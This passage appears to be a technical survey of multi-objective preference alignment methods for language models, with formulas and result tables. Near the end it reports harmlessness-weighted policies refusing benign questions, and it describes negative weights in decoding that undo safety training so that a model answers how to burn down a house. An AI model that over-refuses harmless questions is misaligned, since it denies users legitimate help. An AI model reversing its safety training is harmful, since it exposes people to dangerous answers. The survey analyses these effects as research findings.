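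A policy trained for one aspect can do badly on others. In a test with three aspects, reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone gave Zephyr-7B a reward of 0.76 for helpfulness, but −0.42 for humour and −0.23 for harmlessness. MOPO scored 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17 on the same three aspects, and PARM scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23. These tests limited responses to 64 tokens and used small reward models as judges, so they are weak evidence about long answers.

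### When is a floor better than a weight?

A floor is the natural choice when the requirement has a meaningful unit. Agnihotri and colleagues kept response length within a range by setting one floor on the number of tokens and another on its negative, which caps the length. The average length stayed within the required range, and helpfulness improved. A developer would struggle to guess the weight on length that produces the same result. Agnihotri and colleagues also question what weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean to a user.

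Floors can also reach compromises that weights miss. In the first section's table of imaginary policies, a harmlessness floor of 5 selects L, which no weight could select, because K and N fall below the floor and M is less helpful. Even when a suitable weight exists, it may lie in a very narrow range, as in the example where almost all the change in behaviour happened between weights of 0.50 and 0.57. With a floor, training can search that range automatically.

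But MOPO's floors apply to averages, so a policy can meet a harmlessness floor while giving a few very dangerous answers if its other answers are safe enough. The scores are also preference probabilities, so an extremely dangerous response scores only slightly lower than one that loses most of its comparisons. Enforcing a rule that no single response may break requires a different method.

A weight makes more sense than a floor when further improvement in either aspect is always valuable. With a floor, a policy gets no credit for exceeding the minimum and can't fall slightly short of it in exchange for a large gain elsewhere. If the floor is too high, no policy can satisfy it.

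### Scoring single sentences

An answer can be helpful in its first sentence and wrong in its second. Ordinary DPO gives the whole answer one label, so training raises or lowers the probability of both sentences together. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each sentence on each aspect.

GPT-4o scored every sentence of the responses in HelpSteer2 for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. A separate prompt for each aspect kept one score from influencing another. Each response therefore has a table of scores, with one row per sentence and one column per aspect.

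One of their examples is a three-sentence answer about preparing for a hike. "Choose a suitable route" scores 4 each for clarity, correctness and safety. In the same order, "Lighten gear" scores 2, 3 and 3, and "Stay alert" scores 3, 3 and 4. With equal weights on these three aspects, the sentences average 4, 2.67 and 3.33.

These averages become coefficients in the loss. If the chosen response has more sentences than the rejected one, or the reverse, the method keeps as many sentences from each as the shorter response has. It takes the highest-scoring sentences from the chosen response and the lowest-scoring ones from the rejected response, and matches them up. With $N$ matched sentences, the loss is

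$$-\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(a_{w,k}\,\hat r_{w,k} - a_{l,k}\,\hat r_{l,k}\big),$$

where $\hat r_{w,k}$ and $\hat r_{l,k}$ are the implicit rewards of the matched sentences, summed over their tokens, and $a_{w,k}$ and $a_{l,k}$ are their coefficients. If the hiking answer is the chosen response, the first training step pushes up "Lighten gear" only two thirds as hard as "Choose a suitable route".

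Training penalises a poor sentence in the chosen response only if that sentence's coefficient is negative. If all the coefficients are positive, training raises the probability of a poor sentence less than that of a good one, but doesn't lower it. One way to get negative coefficients for poor sentences is to subtract a middling score of 2 from every score. The rejected response needs its own scale, because with raw scores from 0 to 4, its worst sentences would have the smallest coefficients and training would lower their probability least.

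Scoring each sentence separately helps when aspects conflict in different parts of a response. In an answer about a lost key, training could favour the advice to call a locksmith over the instructions for picking the lock. Conflicts within a sentence remain, because a weighted average still combines that sentence's aspect scores. Some aspects are also hard to score sentence by sentence. Li, He and colleagues note that completeness tends to rise as an answer continues, while clarity tends to fall as the answer becomes repetitive.

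The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The one-aspect version scores sentences only for helpfulness.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | 2D-DPO, one aspect | 2D-DPO, five aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 30.7% | 29.1% | 31.1% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27.1% | 31.7% | 31.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 5.8% | 8.1% | Not reported | 10.9% |

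2D-DPO's gains over DPO were largest for the model with no prior preference training. On the two chat models, adding four more aspects raised the win rate by less than half a point. For Qwen, most of 2D-DPO's advantage over DPO came from scoring sentences. For the Llama chat model, the advantage was only about 0.4 points, mostly from the extra aspects.

Li, He and colleagues also scored Qwen's responses on each aspect. The five-aspect version did best on all five, but the methods hardly differed on safety and correctness. The scoring prompts were the same as those used to make the training data, which may have favoured 2D-DPO.

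## Can one model serve many weightings of the criteria?

Most of the methods so far fix the balance between aspects before training, so a developer who wants a different balance has to train again. A developer can avoid this retraining by combining models that each learned one aspect, or by training a single model that takes the weights in its prompt. In several tests, these approaches matched or beat separate training for each weighting. But equal changes in the weights can produce very unequal changes in behaviour, and extreme weights can produce bad responses.

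### What one model per weighting costs

With weights in steps of 0.1, two aspects give 11 combinations, three give 66, and five give 1,001. Zhou and colleagues needed 4 GPU-hours to train each MODPO policy in their safety experiments, so training 1,001 policies would take about 4,000 GPU-hours. The developer would also have to store and test them all.

Many of these policies would be nearly interchangeable. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) look for a small portfolio of policies that includes a near-optimal one for every weighting. A near-optimal policy scores almost as high on the weighted objective as one trained for exactly those weights.

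The PALM method starts with a fine grid of weights but trains a policy only where the existing ones may not be good enough. It can often check this without training. For example, the best achievable score at a weighting halfway between two others is at most the average of the best scores at those two. If an existing policy already scores close to that limit, PALM skips the weighting. At the end, it removes redundant policies.

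In a test with four HelpSteer aspects, the grid had 14,911 weightings. PALM trained 11 or 12 policies and kept 5. Across four tasks, its portfolios of up to six policies generally came closer to the optimum than equally large portfolios with evenly spaced weights. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. For $d$ aspects, it limits the portfolio to

$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

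policies, where $\mu$ and $\alpha$ set the permitted relative and absolute errors. With two aspects and both settings at 0.1, this allows about 280 policies.

Kim and colleagues also show that evenly spaced weightings can produce nearly the same response. They asked a model "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?" at different weightings of helpfulness and safety. The response at equal weights was almost identical to the one at an extreme weighting. PALM instead selected weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which gave a distinctly different response.

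However, a portfolio with a near-optimal score may not include the compromise a user wants. Among the four imaginary policies in the first section, K and M alone would make a portfolio with a perfect score, because at every weight either K or M has the highest weighted sum. A user who wanted the compromise L would have to settle for one of these two extremes.

### Multiplying policies

Suppose a developer has trained one policy $\pi_k$ for each aspect, all from the same reference model and with the same $\beta$. If each is optimal for its own reward $r_k$, the developer can calculate the optimal policy for any weighted sum without knowing the rewards:

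$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k r_k(x, y)\right) = \prod_k \Big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r_k(x, y)/\beta\big)\Big]^{w_k} \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k}.$$

The middle step works because the weights sum to 1, so the powers of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ multiply to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Each bracket is proportional to a single-aspect policy, by the formula DPO starts from. The optimal policy is therefore the product of the single-aspect policies, each raised to the power of its weight, with the result rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

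For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The helpfulness policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the harmlessness policy gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the products are $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.490$ and $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.374$. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.57 and 0.43. (Averaging the probabilities would give 0.55 and 0.45.)

The product's implicit-reward margin is the weighted average of the separate policies' margins. With equal weights, reward gaps of +4 and −1 give a margin of 1.5, which is correct and matches MODPO. But faults in the separate policies carry over to the product. If one policy's margins have grown too large because its labels were unanimous, its aspect will have too much influence.

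The rescaling is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible response. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* avoids this sum with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which combines the policies one token at a time. For each candidate next token, MOD raises each policy's probability to the power of that policy's weight and multiplies the results across policies. It then picks the token with the highest product.

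The token-by-token product is only an approximation, because it ignores what happens later in the response. Suppose both policies start with token $a$ or token $b$ with equal probability. After $b$, both always write the same ending. After $a$, there are two possible endings. One policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The product over complete responses starts with $a$ only 37.5% of the time, because each ending after $a$ is unlikely under one of the policies. The token-by-token product starts with $a$ 50% of the time.

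The paper also bounds the loss from single-aspect policies that aren't quite optimal. For the product over complete responses, the shortfall on the weighted RLHF objective is at most $2e^C L$, where $L$ is the largest error in any response's log-probability and $C$ bounds how far the policies are from the reference model. Errors add up over a response, so an error of 0.01 per token gives $L = 2$ for 200 tokens. The bound is then at least 4, which may exceed the differences in reward that matter.

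DPO soups average the models' parameters instead, which approximates the product well if training has changed the parameters only slightly. This is not guaranteed for larger changes, and the MOD paper proves that in some cases no average of the parameters gives the optimal policy. In one of its examples, reversing the signs of two matrices inside a model leaves its output unchanged, but averaging the original model with the reversed one would set both matrices to zero. Models trained briefly from the same starting point are unlikely to differ in this way, which helps explain why soups often work.

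| Method | What it averages | When it matches the optimal policy | Cost of generating text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact product | Log-probabilities of complete responses | Always, if the separate policies are optimal | Impractical |
| MOD | Log-probabilities of the next token | If the policies disagree equally along every possible response | Every model runs for every token |
| DPO soups | Parameters | Roughly, if training changed the parameters only slightly | Same as one model |

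In the MOD paper's experiments, MOD, which combines the models' probabilities, generally worked better than averaging their parameters, including for DPO policies trained on BeaverTails. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than with parameter averaging. MOD also did slightly better than a separate reinforcement learning run for each weighting on Reddit summaries, but worse when balancing harmlessness and humour.

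MOD can also combine models of different sizes if they use the same tokens, although its derivation doesn't strictly apply because such models don't share a reference model. One experiment combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models trained with DPO. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1% on a coding test, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, it scored 22.0%, lower than any of the three models alone.

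### Filling the gaps between trained weights

A developer may already have MODPO policies at a few weights and need one at a weight in between. Tsoi and Dönmez tested two shortcuts for this. They trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF with helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, then used the shortcuts to try to match policies trained directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

The first shortcut uses the policy with the nearest weight. The second merges the two neighbouring policies by averaging their adapters, the small sets of added parameters that contain everything training changed. Tsoi and Dönmez also tried choosing the nearest policy from a coarser set, with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1.

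Merging came closest to direct training, with an average gap of 1.14 over the helpfulness and harm scores. The gap was 1.69 for the nearest of the six policies and 2.40 for the nearest of the three. These averages leave out the target of 0.5, which the set of three already contained. The comparison slightly understates how well nearest-policy selection can do, because every target was halfway between two of the six weights and Tsoi and Dönmez always chose the lower one. Choosing the upper one would have reduced the gap from 1.69 to 1.44.

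The next table gives each policy's helpfulness score followed by its harm score. Higher is better for helpfulness and lower is better for harm.

| Target weight | Lower neighbour | Upper neighbour | Merged | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.2, −2.4 | 1.0, 2.1 | −0.9, −0.3 | −0.2, 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.0, 2.1 | 2.4, 5.8 | 1.4, 4.4 | 1.2, 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.4, 5.8 | 4.5, 9.9 | 3.5, 8.1 | 3.5, 7.9 |
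| 0.7 | 4.5, 9.9 | 5.8, 11.8 | 5.1, 10.9 | 3.5, 10.6 |
| 0.9 | 5.8, 11.8 | 8.5, 13.2 | 6.8, 12.4 | 4.8, 12.0 |

At target weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, one of the neighbours is both more helpful and less harmful than the policy trained directly for the target. A large gap can therefore reflect poor direct training rather than a poor shortcut. Each weight had only one training run, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The averages measure how closely the shortcuts reproduce direct training, not how good their responses are.

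### Writing the weights into the prompt

A single model can cover every weighting only if the weights are part of its input. Sun and colleagues sample different weights while training their listwise version of DPO, and write that changing the weights later adjusts the model without retraining. But the policy in their equations doesn't take the weights as input, and their loss is linear in the weights. Averaging the loss over the sampled weightings therefore gives the loss for the average weighting, so the method as written produces one model with a fixed compromise between the criteria.

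Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put the weights in the prompt. Each training step of their method, MO-ODPO, works as follows:

1. Draw random weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and write them at the start of the prompt.
2. Have the current policy write two responses.
3. Score both responses on each aspect with reward models, and add up the scores using the weights.
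4. Mark the response with the higher sum as preferred, and take an ordinary DPO step with the weights still in the prompt.

Suppose response A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and response B scores 0.4 and 0.9. B wins if helpfulness has a weight of 0.5 and harmlessness has the rest, but A wins if the weight on helpfulness rises to 0.7. These opposite labels don't contradict each other because the prompts specify different weights.

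However, the label doesn't record how much better the winner is. A leads by 0.1 at a weight of 0.7 and by 0.4 at a weight of 1, but it is always labelled the winner at both weights, which is the same problem as with unanimous labels. Nothing in the loss makes the policy favour A more strongly at 1 than at 0.7, so the method doesn't aim at the product of policies derived above. It encourages the policy's preference to switch suddenly at a weight of 0.6, although similar prompts and early stopping may smooth out the change.

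Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. MO-ODPO had a better Pareto front than reinforcement learning with weights in the prompt, and than averaging the parameters of models trained with reinforcement learning. Averaging the parameters of single-aspect models trained with online DPO came closer to MO-ODPO. It reached the highest score on each aspect and covered a wider range, but MO-ODPO offered better compromises, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the single-aspect models doing poorly on the aspect they weren't trained for. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which wasn't used in training, also rated MO-ODPO's responses above those of each baseline.

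The results depended on the weights used in training. Gupta and colleagues drew them from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter $\alpha$. Most draws are near the extremes when $\alpha$ is below 1, spread evenly when it is 1, and near equal weights when it is above 1. On the dialogue data, a low $\alpha$ produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, a high $\alpha$ produced a policy that gave much the same balance whatever the weights. The best settings were 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summaries, and a developer would have to find them by trial and error.

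### Training on the hardest weightings

MAESTRO, introduced in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), is designed to remove that search. It also puts the weights in the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), but adjusts the distribution of weights during training. In each round, the policy responds to a few prompts with different weights. The distribution then shifts towards the weightings with the lowest scores, and the policy trains on weights drawn from the new distribution. To stop the aspect with the largest numerical rewards from dominating this choice, MAESTRO compares each response's reward with others in the same batch. The policy is trained with PPO, so the results are evidence for conditioning on weights but not for DPO.

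If two aspects conflict, even the best possible policy has a lower weighted score when the weights are nearly equal than when one aspect has almost all the weight. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that more training would help, and MAESTRO may give extra training to weightings where little improvement is possible.

It still did well in experiments with LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Hypervolume is the area of outcomes that the front matches or beats, so a larger value is better. The last column gives each method's weighted reward at the weighting where it performed worst. Bone soups average the parameters of models trained on uneven mixtures of the aspects, and Panacea builds the weighting into one model's internal layers.

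| Method | GPU-hours | Hypervolume | Worst weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 0.76 |
| Parameter averaging | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone soups | At least 18.78 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| A separate PPO policy for each of 11 weightings | 101.94 | Not reported | Not reported |

MAESTRO's front also matched or exceeded that of the 11 separate policies. It uses fewer resources than parameter averaging, mainly because it trains one model instead of two. On summaries, it had no clear lead. Its hypervolume was 1.48, compared with 1.47 for bone soups, and bone soups did better at their worst weighting.

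Lee and colleagues also rescored the dialogue responses with reward models not used in training, and MAESTRO still scored higher. But responses were limited to 128 tokens and the original reward models were small, so the tests provide little evidence about long answers.

Lee and colleagues had less success when they tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on the same model. The model's responses hardly changed with the weights, and further training improved the responses but didn't widen their range. They attribute this to their setting, since Gupta and colleagues used a larger model, trained all its parameters and trained for longer. If both of the policy's responses are similar on each aspect, changing the weights rarely changes which one is preferred, so training does little to make the policy respond to the weights.

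In one test, MAESTRO itself gave nearly identical summaries at every weighting. The two aspects were overall quality, as scored by a different reward model, and faithfulness to the original post. Separate PPO policies trained for each weighting also differed only slightly from one another. Lee and colleagues explain that the two reward models ranked responses almost independently, so there was little trade-off to learn.

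The aspects can lack conflict in this sense even though the reward models ranked 56% of response pairs in opposite orders, because a high conflict rate doesn't rule out a response that is good on both aspects. Suppose each aspect is simply good or bad, and all four combinations are equally common. Leaving out ties, the aspects conflict on half of the pairs, but one response in four is good on both. Such a response is best under any weighting that gives both aspects some weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces one 99% of the time with equal weights and 88% of the time with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In this case, the collapse is not a failure, because a single response serves almost everyone.

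### Telling the model which aspects each response won

*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MCDPO, a method for image generators. The model receives a list of labels instead of weights. Each label records whether an image won, lost or tied against another image on one aspect.

Suppose image A is more beautiful than image B but matches the prompt less well. The label list for A is $\gamma = (+1, -1)$ and the list for B is $-\gamma = (-1, +1)$. Let $s(A, \gamma)$ be the implicit reward of A when the model receives the list $\gamma$. The loss is

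$$-\log \sigma\Big(\big[s(A, \gamma) - s(B, \gamma)\big] + \big[s(B, -\gamma) - s(A, -\gamma)\big]\Big).$$

Training makes image A more likely relative to image B when the description is "wins on beauty, loses on matching the prompt", and does the reverse when the description is the opposite. Swapping the two images leaves the loss unchanged, so it doesn't matter which one a labeller preferred overall. To generate an image, a user asks for a win on every aspect.

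This stops the instructions from contradicting each other, and Jang and colleagues argue that it turns conflicting pairs from a problem into a useful signal. But the pair above trains the model only on the descriptions "win, lose" and "lose, win". The user asks for "win, win", which appears in training only in pairs where the aspects agree. A model could fit all the labels by learning each description separately, and the conflicting pairs would then contribute nothing to the images users want.

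Conflicting pairs help only if the model learns what each part of the description means and combines the parts. MCDPO encourages this by randomly replacing some labels with ties during training, so a conflicting pair can also teach the model what "wins on beauty" means on its own.

A model that combines the aspects perfectly still has to trade them off. Suppose its implicit reward multiplies each aspect's reward by that aspect's label and adds the results. If image A leads image B by 2 on beauty and trails by 1 on matching the prompt, its combined lead is 3 under "win, lose" and 1 under "win, win". If A trails by 4 instead, its combined lead is 6 under "win, lose" but −2 under "win, win". The pair has the same labels in both cases, so they don't determine which image to prefer when the user wants both qualities, and the method leaves that conflict until generation.

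The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fit this concern. The table gives win rates against the original model, based on automatic scores for beauty and for how well the image matches the prompt. Diffusion-DPO adapts ordinary DPO to image generators.

| Prompt set | Beauty, Diffusion-DPO | Beauty, MCDPO | Match, Diffusion-DPO | Match, MCDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickV2 | 65.1% | 91.9% | 57.8% | 57.6% |
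| PartiPrompts | 60.7% | 92.5% | 53.5% | 50.7% |
| HPDv2 | 66.6% | 94.3% | 56.7% | 51.8% |

MCDPO's images were far more beautiful than Diffusion-DPO's, and its average over six automatic scores was about 14 points higher on each prompt set. But its images didn't match the prompts better on any of the three sets, and matched them clearly worse on two, so separating the labels did not make the two aspects improve equally.

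An advantage of MCDPO is that a user can adjust the aspects during generation. The program compares what the model would produce given "win" and given "lose", and moves the image further toward "win". The user can set the strength of this push for each aspect.

### Who chooses the weights?

The methods above leave the choice of weights to a user or developer, but a weight's effect is hard to predict. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness finds that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 don't produce the behaviour they wanted. One reason is that, as with MODPO, the effect of a weight depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Kim and colleagues suggest showing users a few policies with sample responses and letting them choose.

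*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes a method that infers the weights from each prompt. This makes sense when the prompt shows which criteria matter, as a request for medical advice or a joke usually does. But two users who ask the same question get the same weights, even if they want different kinds of answer.

Extreme weights cause problems. If harmlessness has all the weight, the objective doesn't favour a safe, useful answer over an equally safe refusal. A faulty reward model can make this worse. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Lee and colleagues found that policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?". The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a different one penalised them. The problem affected every method they tested.

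MOD also accepts negative weights, which reverse an aspect. With a weight of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, it squares the helpfulness policy's probability for each token and divides by the harmlessness policy's. Suppose the helpfulness policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and the harmlessness policy gives them 0.001 and 0.5. The first token then scores 20 times as high as the second, mainly because the harmlessness policy gives it such a low probability. The negative weight thus tends to favor tokens that safety training made less likely. In the MOD paper's tests, moving from weights of 1 and 0 to weights of 5 and −4 lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88, and the model answered a question about burning down a house.

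Tsoi and Dönmez warn that, even within the normal range, someone can shift the balance towards helpfulness to get less safe responses. They argue that the people affected should decide which trade-offs a system offers. A developer who lets users adjust the balance therefore also needs to decide how far they can adjust it.
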